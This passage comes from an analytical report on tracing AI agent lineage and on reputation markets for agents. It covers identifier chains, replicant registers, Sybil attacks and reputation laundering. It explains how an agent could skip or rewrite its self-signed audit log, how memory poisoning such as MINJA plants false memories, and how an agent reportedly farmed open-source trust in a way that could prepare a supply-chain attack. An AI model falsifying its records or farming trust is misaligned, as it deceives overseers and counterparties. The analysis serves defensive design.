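The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is one person's proposal for how agents should send each other requests. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, sets out the identifiers that would let a regulator or counterparty reconstruct what an agent did. The document is an Internet-Draft dated 1 June 2026 and was due to expire on 3 December unless Hood renewed it. It arranges the identifiers in layers:

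| Layer | Identifiers | What they pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Agent-ID, Owner-ID | The agent, and the person or organisation accountable for it |
| Context | Session-ID, Task-ID | The session or job to which several actions belong |
| Interaction | Request-ID, Response-ID, Action-ID | One request, the reply to it, and the act that followed |
| Governance | Evaluation-ID, Decision-ID | The check before the act, and the verdict |
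| Audit | Audit-ID | The signed record that contains all the others |

The Agent-ID is a fingerprint of the agent's origin document, which Hood calls the Agent Genesis. The fingerprint is a fixed-length number computed from the document's text, and changing a single character produces a different number. A governance platform, the organisation that registers agents, signs the document. The document includes the owner, so changing the owner also changes the Agent-ID.

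If Tern used AGTP, B's approval of invoice 301 would go like this:

1. Tern's accounts agent asks B to approve the invoice and attaches a new Request-ID.
2. The governance platform checks the request against Tern's rules. It stores what it examined under an Evaluation-ID, and its verdict and reasons under a Decision-ID. The verdict can be to permit, deny, permit with conditions or defer. The platform signs both records with its own key.
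3. B approves the invoice and gives the act an Action-ID.
4. B puts all these identifiers into one record, adds the Audit-ID of its previous record, and signs the whole thing.
5. The fingerprint of the signed record becomes the new Audit-ID, which B will include in its next record.

In symbols, aₙ = H(Rₙ), where H is the fingerprint function, Rₙ is the agent's nth signed record, and Rₙ contains aₙ₋₁. The first record has 64 zeros in place of an earlier Audit-ID. As in Sharif's log, changing an old record would break the chain. It would also invalidate B's signature on that record.

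An investigator starts with the record of the approval, checks its fingerprint and signature, and follows the Audit-IDs back to B's first record. The investigator then fetches the platform's evaluation and verdict and confirms that B was not suspended at the time. If B's action depended on another agent's, B's record must also cite that agent's record, so the investigator can follow a job through several agents.

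The chain reliably identifies Tern, through the Owner-ID, but not always Ines. A separate field identifies whoever delegated the particular request, but it appears only if the server is set up to check an outside login credential and the check succeeds.

#### How AGTP treats a changed agent

AGTP treats a change of owner differently from a change of model. In the main specification (Hood, 2026), the origin document includes the owner, a broad category of behaviour, the permitted types of action and the issuer's key. It can refer to the agent's software package, but it has no field for the model, instructions or memory. Tern could therefore move B to another model and keep the Agent-ID. If Tern sold B unchanged to a competitor, B would need a new origin document and get a new Agent-ID.

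The chain is useful for assigning blame but much less useful for finding a fault. It can show that B approved invoice 301, but none of the identifiers in B's signed record shows which model or which version of the notes B was using. To work out why B approved the invoice, Tern would still need entries 2 and 4 of its own log.

AGTP also records little about descent. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a public log of what happens to each Agent-ID. It initially defines five kinds of entry, for registration, suspension, reinstatement, planned retirement and permanent revocation. None of the five covers renaming, copying, merging or respawning, though platforms can register more kinds.

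A notice of planned retirement may identify a successor, but that field is optional and the public log's entry format has no place for it. D's first record could cite B's last one because D was continuing B's work, but the citation would not show what B's notes contained.

Copying can also split the chain of records if the copies keep one Agent-ID and one key, as A, B and C might. If the parent's last record was number 57, A and B would each sign a record that follows it. Someone who traced B's branch backwards would find nothing wrong and might never learn that A's branch existed. Anyone who had both branches would have good evidence of a copy, because an agent that follows the rules never signs two records with the same predecessor. Giving each copy its own Agent-ID would avoid the split, but Tern would then have to record somewhere else that the copies are related.

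Hood never allows a platform to reissue an Agent-ID, so that a new agent cannot inherit the trust of a revoked one. But an agent's readable label becomes available again 90 days after the platform revokes or deprecates the agent. An old email or a blocklist that gives only the label could then point to the wrong agent. An operator should therefore keep a record of every old name and the dates it was in use.

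The drafts are also unfinished. A public log entry for a new agent has to contain its Agent-ID, but the platform is supposed to compute the Agent-ID only after the log has issued a receipt for that entry. Hood will have to change one of these rules before anyone can follow both. He works for a company called Nomotic and has patents pending on two related file formats.

### Replicants and collections

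AGTP records what an agent did but does little to address agents that create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses them directly. It proposes a register in which every agent has an entry tied to a legal person, and software that checks each act against the agent's contracts and policies before the act goes ahead.

They call any agent that another agent creates a replicant, whether it is a copy of its creator or a sub-agent with a different function. An agent and its replicants form a collection, whose members all act under authority from one responsible legal person. A1, the sub-agent that A created to buy brake pads, is therefore a replicant even though it is not a copy of A. B is a replicant only if Parts Buyer made the copy itself. In Tern's log, Ines approved the copying, so B's entry should lead to her decision.

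Suppose A wants to create A1:

1. Before A starts work, Tern writes a replication policy. It sets whether A may create agents and for what purpose, how many, and how many generations deep. It also sets which models and computers they may use, how much they may spend and how long their credentials last.
2. When A tries to create A1, the checking software compares the request with the policy and can refuse it.
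3. If the request passes, the register adds A1 as a child entry under A. A1's permissions cannot exceed A's.
4. A1 buys the brake pads, and its acts go into a record that Tern can read.
5. When A1 finishes, the same policy requires its removal from service.

The child entry records the agent's parent, which AGTP does not. An investigator can therefore trace A1 to A, and A to the person responsible, without guessing from matching names or similar behaviour.

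Under common law, an agent generally may not hand its authority to someone else unless the principal has agreed, because the principal chose that agent for its judgment. Blycha and colleagues point out that this rule does not apply to AI agents, which are not agents in law, but they think the reason for it may apply even more strongly to software that can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. They therefore propose getting the principal's agreement in advance, through the policy, so Ines never approves A1 itself. To establish what she did approve, an investigator needs the version of the policy in force when A created A1, so Tern has to keep old policies as well as old notes.

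Company registers are a rough precedent. A parent company and its subsidiary have separate entries, and in many countries their filings show which owns the other. But a subsidiary is a legal person with its own debts, and its parent usually doesn't have to pay them if the subsidiary fails. A replicant gets its own entry without becoming a legal person, so Tern could not avoid a bad debt by leaving it with A1.

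A large collection can also overwhelm the people supervising it. If A has 200 replicants and each asks Ines for a decision, she will not read the requests carefully. Blycha and colleagues propose capping the collection's total rate of requests. Above the cap, the software would narrow what the collection may do or stop it from growing until Ines catches up. No agent could approve a request from a replicant it had created, because the collection would then be supervising itself.

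Nobody has shown that this works at scale. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare ways of governing a collection, such as treating every replicant equally or combining a few overall limits with individual ones. They also warn against delaying registration, because a register started later cannot recover who created the agents that already exist or which replicants those agents have already made.

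### Where the record fails

A research agent might start 300 helpers that each exist for milliseconds, just long enough to read one web page. Giving every helper a key, a registration and a signed history could take longer than the work itself. The operator could instead write one entry for the whole batch, with its shared configuration and its creator, and add individual entries only for helpers that buy, send or change something. Hood similarly requires an Action-ID for acts that change something but not for searches and summaries, although those still produce a record. However, if one helper misreads a page and the error ends up in an order for 4,000 wheels, the batch entry shows only that the mistake came from one of the 300 helpers.

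**Copies outside the operator's systems.** Someone who steals Tern's instructions and notes can run them on another computer without creating an entry in Tern's log, so the lack of an entry does not prove that no copy exists. Blycha and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot stop people from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the register. They rely on banks, airlines and other registered parties to refuse to deal with such a copy, which limits what it can obtain but does not reveal where it came from. They also suggest requiring registered agents to report any unregistered agent they meet.

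**Logs the agent can write to.** In the AGTP identifier chain, B signs and stores the records of its own actions. The chain exposes later changes to a record, but it cannot stop B from writing a false one. B could also approve a tenth invoice without recording it. Its next record would follow the ninth, so the chain would look complete. B could even use its key to rewrite and re-sign its whole history undetected, unless someone outside had kept one of the old Audit-IDs.

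The main protection is that other parties have records of the same events. The governance platform should have a verdict on the tenth invoice, and whoever received B's reply should have a copy of B's record. That copy is little help if the supplier holding it is fictitious, but the payment company would also have a record of the payment. It is safer still if software that B cannot alter writes the log.

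The public log in AGTP is better protected from agents because the governance platform signs its entries, but it covers registration and revocation, not invoices. The operator may also own the platform. In Hood's sample document, the issuer for the fictional Acme Corporation's agent is at Acme's own web address, so Acme could forge the agent's history even though the agent could not. A dishonest platform could register a nonexistent agent, backdate an entry or show different logs to different people. Outsiders can catch the last of these by comparing their copies, but Hood leaves the rules for independent witnesses to a later draft.

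**Cost.** Fingerprints take up almost no space, so the expense comes from storing the texts they were made from. If Tern deletes notes 31, an investigator cannot tell from the fingerprint what they said. Tern rents its model, so it can record which model B used but cannot store the weights. If the developer withdraws the model, an investigator can no longer rerun B's decision. A reasonable compromise is to keep full texts for agents that spend money or sign contracts, and to delete the rest after a fixed period.

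A good lineage record can compromise privacy because it is also a detailed history of what someone's agents have done. AGTP links every action to one agent and one owner, and Hood's main specification lets any caller read the action records unless the operator restricts access. A competitor could use them to learn how often Tern orders and from whom. Hood suggests pseudonyms for owners, or several Agent-IDs under separate owner identifiers for anyone who wants to keep activities separate. The second option protects privacy by removing connections that an investigator would need.

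European law also gives people a right to have personal data erased, which is difficult in a log that nobody may edit. Hood proposes blanking the personal fields while preserving the chain. But an Audit-ID is the fingerprint of the whole signed record, so blanking Ines's name would change the fingerprint and break the link to the next record. Tern could avoid this by logging only a random reference number and keeping her name in a separate file. Erasing the name would then leave the chain intact, but a later investigator could no longer learn from the chain who had authorised B.

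## Reputation when a bad name can be dropped

Sellers on the parts marketplace do not know that Northgate Components is Tern under another name. Economists use the term whitewashing for dropping a name with a bad record and coming back under a new one. Tern may have done this, or it may only have wanted a separate brand for the marketplace. A seller cannot tell which, because a fraudster's new name, a harmless new brand and a company that opened last week all have the same empty record.

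### How a rating disciplines a seller

A rating helps customers predict what a seller will do and makes cheating expensive. Hu and colleagues give the examples of eBay, where sellers with strong histories can charge more, and Uber, which may remove drivers whose rating falls too low. Suppose a seller makes €200 a month from customers who trust its rating. If it keeps a €300 payment without sending the goods, and the resulting review drives those customers away for a year, it loses €2,400.

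Some sellers will pay to protect a rating. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the item had cost and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

The threat of a bad review works only if the next customer is likely to see it. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund on people who help strangers so that others will help them later. This kind of cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If a favour costs €10 and is worth €50 to the recipient, that chance has to exceed 20%. Every change of name lowers the chance. eBay let users change their names but kept their old comments attached. As Friedman and Resnick point out, anyone could still register again with a new email address and no trace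 of the comments.

### Why free names make newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick analyse a game in which players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. In every round, some players leave for good and the same number arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

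If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate, except with a player who broke the rule in the last round. Cheating gains a player 1 point now but usually loses them more than that in the next round. If names are free, a player can cheat, take the 2 points and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. If the players instead agreed that any cheating ends cooperation for everybody, one vandal or one mistaken keypress would end it.

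Players can be discouraged from dropping a bad name if starting again puts them at a disadvantage. Newcomers must cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that an average stay lasts ten rounds. Under Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players must then cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, if the population is large and mistakes are rare. A newcomer loses about 1.05 points in the first round and recovers half of that by cheating later newcomers, for a net loss of about 0.53 points out of a possible 10.

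Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better. The proof assumes a large population, random pairing, limited stays, free changes of name, and a small but lasting rate of mistakes or malice. The 5% loss grows as stays get shorter, reaching about 14% when the average stay lasts four rounds. An operator that gave every short-lived instance its own name and rating would pay dues again for each one.

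In real markets, a newcomer's dues can be worse terms. A new seller on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a new buyer may have to wait for a cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return. Dues can also take the form of suspicion. After an impostor deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to prove that they were parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

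The game also assumes that the public history is accurate. Friedman and Resnick leave aside whether people report each other's behaviour honestly, which matters a great deal if one person can pose as many reviewers.

### Fake reviewers

A Sybil attack uses many false identities to sway a system that counts them as separate. The attacker can use them to fake a good record or ruin somebody else's, whereas a whitewasher only escapes a bad one. Hu and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Douceur's 2002 paper for the basic result that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities.

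In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved a related limit on the formulas that turn ratings into scores. No formula can have all three of these properties:

- **Symmetric.** The scores do not change if someone relabels the participants, which is how Traupman defines the term. Only the pattern of ratings matters, not whose they are.
- **Sybil-proof.** Nobody can gain by creating false identities.
- **Nontrivial.** The formula does more than, say, give everyone the same score.

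An attacker can copy an entire honest marketplace, with fake buyers who rate fake sellers in the same pattern. A symmetric formula must then give the best fake seller the same score as the best real one.

The result does not rule out asymmetric formulas, which treat some participants differently from others. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these are Sybil-proof. For example, a brake supplier could start from the five companies it already trusts and count another company's ratings only to the extent that those five vouch for that company. The fake marketplace would then have no influence, because nobody the supplier trusts has vouched for anyone in it. The disadvantage is that an honest newcomer whom nobody vouches for has no influence either.

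*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments. It limits the total amount of money that honest agents make available to a group of identities. If the limit is €1,000, it stays at €1,000 even if a fraudster in the group adds ten thousand fake identities that all vouch for one another. An ordinary reputation score sets no such limit, so a buyer's agent that sees a score of 98 might send €50 or €50,000.

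### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

Customers trust a highly rated agent with more money, so a good reputation also increases how much it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off. Suppose Tern starts buying parts for small bicycle shops, which pay Northgate in advance. Northgate earns a fee on each order, but it could keep the money instead and come back under another name.

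| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Northgate's average score, from 0 to 1 |
| M | The depth of its record, from 0 to 1 |
| v(F,M) | The volume of business that this reputation attracts |
| θ | The share of that volume Northgate could steal |
| f | Its fee, as a share of volume |
| κR | The cost of starting again after cheating |
| κS | The stake, a deposit set as a share of volume |
| a | What each unit of the deposit could have earned elsewhere |

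A higher score and ratings from more customers both attract business, and each helps more when the other is strong. A perfect score from two customers brings in less work than the same score from two hundred. If Northgate cheats, whoever holds its stake confiscates it, which is called slashing.

#### How large a stake has to be

For a single period, the comparison goes like this:

1. If Northgate cheats, it takes θv, loses a stake of κS·v and pays κR to start again. It ends up with (θ − κS)v − κR.
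2. If it stays honest, it earns fv but gives up the a·κS·v that its deposit could have earned. It ends up with (f − a·κS)v.
3. Cheating therefore pays more if [θ − f − (1 − a)κS]v > κR.
4. The temptation is greatest when the volume is greatest, which is at a perfect score with the deepest record, v(1,1). The stake that just removes it is

κS = (θ − f − κR/v(1,1)) / (1 − a).

The required stake falls as the cost of re-entry rises. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from a real market, let v(1,1) = 1, θ = 0.5, f = 0.1 and a = 0.05. If new names are free, the stake has to be about 42% of volume. If starting again costs 0.05, the stake has to be 0.35/0.95, or about 37%. If it costs 0.30, a stake of about 11% is enough.

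Suppose the shops pay Northgate €10,000 a month and starting again costs €500. The stake is then about €3,684. Northgate would end up with €816 whether it cheated or stayed honest. If it cheated, it would take €5,000, lose the stake and pay €500 to start again. If it stayed honest, it would earn €1,000 in fees and give up €184 on the deposit.

The threshold leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty less attractive, and future income, which usually makes it more attractive. It also assumes that someone always detects the theft and takes the stake. If Northgate lost its stake only half the time but still paid €500 to start again, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 78%.

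#### What changes over many periods

An agent that plans ahead also considers the fees it would lose by cheating. Gatta and colleagues add a discount factor, β, which is how much €1 in the next period is worth today. In the simplest case, there is no stake and reputation changes very slowly. A better reputation then increases the temptation to cheat if

θ > f/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on one unit of business. With a fee of 0.1 and β = 0.95, it is 2. This exceeds the 0.5 Northgate could steal, so a better reputation gives it more reason to stay honest. With β = 0.75, the fees are worth only 0.4, less than it could steal, so a better reputation increases the temptation. An operator that plans to leave the market soon is in the second case, and its high rating may be what makes a final theft worthwhile.

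Gatta and colleagues also compare two outcomes for an agent that cheats: keeping its name with a lower score, or having to start afresh with almost no record. They prove that keeping the name makes cheating at least as attractive as starting afresh does, provided the damaged name is still better than a new one and expectations about the future are the same in both cases. When they solved the full model numerically, forcing agents to start afresh generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice.

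Whitewashing is still harmful. Keeping the name is attractive in the model because one theft damages it so little. For example, suppose an agent's score and depth are both 0.9, and each period's events count for 10% of both. Under the formulas in the numerical work, cheating lowers the score to 0.81, and the agent still attracts about 95% of its former business. A fresh name would attract about 1% of the maximum. A rating system could punish theft much more severely, but where new names are free, no punishment can leave an agent worse off than starting again under a new name, because the agent can drop the old one.

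In the model, a larger stake never improves the quality of an honest agent's work and may lower it, because extra business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore favour the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If the staked money could earn a lot elsewhere, a larger stake can even make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, though under their assumptions not enough to turn an honest agent into a cheat. They suggest paying interest on the stake to reduce the problem. They have not yet fitted the model to data from real agent markets.

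### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record kept by many independent computers, and anyone can open an account on it without giving a name. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed using Ethereum to help agents assess strangers. The system went live in January 2026 and has three parts.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number linked to the owner's account and to a file describing the agent's services. It does not establish who the owner is, how many other agents the owner has, or whether the agent works. The owner can also transfer the registration to someone else, who could then run a different agent under the same good record.

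The Reputation Registry stores scores that other accounts give the agent. Reviewers can add labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and a link to evidence. The registry does not set a scale, check that the reviewer ever used the agent, or specify how to combine the scores. An agent's owner and authorised operators may not rate it, but an owner can open another account and rate it from there.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the same job. Other systems must handle rewards and penalties for the checkers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working version of the registry on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026.

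The designers knew about the danger of fake reviewers. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later text of the proposal, Sybil attacks are still possible, and other companies should build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating to see how the registries worked without such systems:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
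| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who look like Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers' are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

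To find likely Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers with a common source. A common source is evidence of Sybils but not proof, since unrelated people may get their first coins from the same exchange. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than the behavior of independent customers. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly accept.

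Manipulation is cheap because the registry's own summary is a plain average of whatever numbers reviewers enter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but people could still raise an average more slowly by adding many perfect scores. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about three cents on Base.

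Fraudsters also had little to steal. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, though that was 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that anyone lost money because of a false rating. Their results show that the scores were useless as evidence of trustworthiness, and that customers would need better evidence before sending agents larger sums.

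Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median instead of an average, proof of payment with each rating, and a limit on each principal's influence. A median is hard to move if an agent has hundreds of honest ratings, but rated agents on these blockchains had only two to seven ratings on average, so a few fake ratings could outnumber the honest ones. Proof of payment would raise the cost of a fake rating, but a fraudster who owns both the paying and the receiving account gets the money back. The limit per principal would help most, but it is also the hardest to apply where accounts are anonymous.

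Some services already filter ratings themselves. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* ignores ratings outside the range from 0 to 100 and counts only labels on an approved list. It gives an agent with no qualifying ratings a score of 0, so an honest newcomer starts with the lowest possible score.

An agent can also escape a bad record by moving to another blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found no significant relationship between an agent's scores on different blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would let an owner link an agent's registrations under one main account. Penalties would stay with that account even if the owner later removed the link. An owner who never linked the registrations, or who opened a new main account, would still have a clean record.

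### Kai Gritun and reputation farming

Dues deter cheats because they take time or money. An AI agent can greatly reduce the time or money that some kinds of dues require by doing the work itself. In *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket, Gooding describes an agent that called itself Kai Gritun. Within two weeks of creating a GitHub account, it opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 95 code repositories. Maintainers accepted several of the changes, including some to the major projects Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn.

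The agent's GitHub account did not disclose that it was an AI, but its emails to maintainers did. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database, that it had at least six accepted changes to OpenClaw and was looking for more projects. OpenClaw is the program that also ran the agent in the matplotlib case.

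Socket warned that "reputation farming" of this kind could prepare for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that many other programs rely on. Checking whether each contribution is genuine would not be enough, because useful contributions can earn the trust a later attack needs as well as fake ones can.

In Gatta and colleagues' model, such an agent quickly builds up M, the depth of its record. This also lowers κR, the burden of dropping a bad name, because much of that burden is the slow work of rebuilding a reputation. One operator could also run fifty accounts, build a good record on each, then use one for an attack and keep the other forty-nine. Meanwhile, maintainers have to review all the proposed changes, and they may become more suspicious of people contributing for the first time.

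### Who pays for each remedy

Every remedy either makes a new name more expensive or makes it less useful. They differ in who bears the cost.

| Remedy | Who pays | What an honest newcomer loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Everyone who registers | The fee | It excludes poor users before it deters rich ones |
| Deposit | Cheats lose the deposit, and honest agents lose what it could have earned | The use of the money | Someone has to decide who cheated |
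| Dues | Newcomers | Good terms, until it has a record | An agent can pay dues under many names at once |
| Verified principal | Whoever runs the checks, and probably users through fees | Time and some privacy | A fraudster can hire a stranger to register |

**Entry fees.** Charging a fee for each new name is simple, and nobody has to judge who misbehaved, but the right amount is hard to set. Friedman and Resnick imagine a game in which taking part is worth at most 10 points to any player over their whole stay, and cheating once gains 1 point. A unit of money is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. The fee must be above 100 to deter a rich player from cheating and registering again, but no poor player would pay more than 10 to join. Operators of AI agents differ at least this much in wealth. A fee that a student could afford for one agent would not deter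 a criminal group that expects to steal thousands of euros with each name.

The organiser could divide the fees among the players, so that honest players would get their money back on average. But players who stay only briefly would still lose money, and others might stay just to collect their share.

A deposit costs an honest agent much less than a fee of the same size, because the agent can get it back. In the euro example, Northgate ties up €3,684 but gives up only €184 a month, though that is still 18% of its fees. A deposit set as a share of volume is also fairly affordable for newcomers, since an agent that handles €100 a month would stake about €37.

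Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit needs a central authority to decide when an agent has forfeited it. This may be easy when a payment never arrived, but much harder when a shop claims that Northgate bought the wrong brakes and Northgate blames the shop's instructions. A dishonest or careless authority could take an honest agent's deposit, and newcomers may be unable to assess that risk.

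**Dues** require no authority and no money up front, and established users can impose them by being cautious. They are hardest on honest newcomers, who accept worse terms because of what others have done. They also protect established companies from competition. If customers send only small orders to new agents, a better agent may take months to win business from a worse one. Kai Gritun's record suggests that agents that work quickly and cheaply may weaken the deterrent without easing the burden on the people who compete with them.

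**Verified principals.** If every agent's record also counts for or against a verified person or company, a new name no longer helps a cheat. The privacy cost may be smaller than it looks. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, of which each person can get only one for each marketplace or community. They explain the method with an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. An applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside.
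2. An intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has not applied before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside too, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the other members.

The intermediary knows that the applicant has an identifier but not which one. In practice, cryptography replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess by watching which new name appears just after someone applies, so applicants should wait before using theirs. People could also keep using ordinary names, but other members would have good reason to distrust them.

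The scheme suits agents because all of an operator's agents would share one record, so a bad review of one would count against the others. For companies, however, the limit of one identifier would have to apply to the ultimate owner. Otherwise, an operator could get a second identifier by registering another company.

A marketplace can use different remedies for different transactions. A seller who receives a first order from Northgate can ask for payment in advance. This is a form of dues, but an honest buyer loses only the use of its money for a few days. Bicycle shops that pay Northgate in advance, however, risk losing their money. They could start with small orders, but before sending €10,000 they would need a deposit they could claim or a verified company they could sue.

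## Whether a past record predicts an agent whose parts can change

A verified company cannot escape a bad record by changing its name, but a good record can mislead. Suppose 300 sellers have rated Northgate Components as a reliable payer, and Tern then moves its agents to a cheaper model. The name, account and ratings stay the same, but none of the ratings describes the agent that will place the next order.

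Hu and colleagues think this makes reputation unusable for language-model agents. They argue that reputation depends on eight conditions that agents cannot meet, and that better engineering will not change this. They would replace reputation with limits on what agents can do and constant monitoring.

### The eight conditions

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent acts, people judge what it did, their judgments form a record, and the record affects who will deal with the agent next. The table lists the conditions the loop needs, with an example of how each could fail at Tern.

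| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail at Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party with the record is the one that will act next | Tern replaces the agent behind the account |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | A new model checks invoices less carefully |
| Iteration | The same parties meet repeatedly, so future business is at stake | B ends before a seller deals with it again |
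| Memory | Both the rated party and the community remember what happened | Tern wipes B's notes |
| Observability | Other people can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Sellers never hear about the false invoices |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad record costs the rated party enough to change what it does | B's weights stay the same after a bad review |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Tern opens an account as Northgate |
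| Social learning | Others see the penalty and adjust their own conduct | A and C get no information about why B ended |

In this account, all eight conditions depend on having a body. People persist, suffer when others shut them out, and cannot copy themselves, so they meet most of the conditions without anyone having to arrange it.

However, the list does not separate a record's two uses, deterrence and prediction. Sanction sensitivity and social learning matter only for deterrence. A review can help a cyclist choose a tyre even though it cannot change how the tyre behaves. In reply to a similar point about marketplace reviews, Hu and colleagues say that manufacturers are liable for defects and that products, unlike agents, are materially stable. So if a record is used only for prediction, their case rests mostly on persistent identity and behavioural continuity.

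### Why agents might fail them

An agent's parts can change while its name stays the same, and one name can also cover several agents. A coordinating agent may pass tasks to helpers that run on different models, and a customer cannot tell whose work the record reflects.

An agent's persona can change with a single instruction. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Deshpande and colleagues in which assigning ChatGPT a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. They also cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that therapy-style and philosophical conversations make a model drift from its usual assistant persona about seven times as fast. These results show that behaviour can shift a lot, but they are weaker evidence of how much it shifts in an agent that has one set of instructions and processes invoices all day.

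Any lesson an agent learns from a penalty has to be in its context or notes, where someone can delete or falsify it. In an attack called MINJA, Dong and colleagues planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an agent's context includes a statement that it has been punished. The agent may express remorse, but this disappears when the context resets.

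Finally, an operator can delete a punished instance and start an identical copy within seconds.

### Three ways to launder a record

An operator can change an agent's parts and keep its good reputation, which Hu and colleagues call config-swap laundering. Suppose Northgate earned its 300 ratings with a model that checked every invoice. If Tern then installs a cheaper model that approves any invoice under €1,000, the marketplace still shows the old ratings. This can happen without Tern intending to deceive anyone, because cloud companies routinely update models without changing their names.

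**Starting afresh.** Clean-slate laundering is the whitewashing that cheap names make possible.

**Copying a trusted agent.** In fork laundering, someone copies an agent, alters the copy and profits from its resemblance to the original. A thief with Parts Buyer's instructions and notes could rebuild it and add an instruction to send some payments to the thief's account. The thief could then offer the copy to small bicycle shops, claiming it is the agent Tern uses. Without those files, the thief could send Parts Buyer many requests and train a replica on the answers.

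The thief's copy would have no ratings, so it would fool only people who judge an agent by its manner or brand. A shop that checked the account or key would see that the copy was new. If Tern itself made the copy and gave it the same account, the copy would inherit the ratings too.

Verifying the company behind an account prevents a fresh start, and checking keys detects most outside copies. Neither check detects a change of parts, so config-swap laundering is the most serious of the three for a seller who already knows that Northgate is Tern.

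### What the identity tests measured

Hu and colleagues describe *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) as the strongest empirical evidence that agents cannot keep a stable identity. Perrier and Bennett gave GPT-4o mini a profile with a name, a role and directives, and scored it on five measures in each of five experiments. Every score in their main results is 0 or 1.

| Measure | What it tests | Experiments with a score of 1 |
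|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Whether separately started copies describe themselves as the profile does | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Whether the agent recalls facts from earlier in a session | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Whether it gives the same answer to reworded questions | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Whether its self-description and goals stay the same in a later session | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | Whether it returns to its original state after a misleading instruction and a correction | 1 of 5 |

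Hu and colleagues rely on the first row. The identifiability score is

I = max over r of (1/N) × the number of copies j for which d(Iⱼ, r) ≤ δ.

N is the number of copies, Iⱼ is copy j's description of itself, and r is an acceptable description taken from the profile. The distance d measures how much two texts differ in meaning or wording, and δ is the largest distance that still counts as a match. A score of 0.0 means that no copy's description was within δ of an acceptable one.

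Agents that agree with one another and are right could still score 0.0. Suppose the profile says "Tern Procurement, which orders components and approves suppliers' invoices", and every copy answers, "I buy bicycle parts for Tern." If δ, the largest difference allowed between an answer and the profile, is small enough, every copy fails. Perrier and Bennett write that a score of 0.0 "does not mean a total lack of identity", and suggest relaxing the strict match.

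The test also concerns what an agent says about itself, whereas a seller wants to know whether it will pay. Perrier and Bennett gave their agents planning tasks as well, and found that poor identifiability did not always prevent good planning. Other measures do give some reason for concern. In the consistency experiment, for example, the agent answered reworded factual questions inconsistently. But the study used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even when it was released in 2024, so it is weak support for a claim about all language-model agents.

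A later benchmark, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), is closer to what a marketplace needs. It tests whether an installed agent keeps its identity across new conversations while its operator can make and reverse authorised updates.

### RepuNet, where reputation worked

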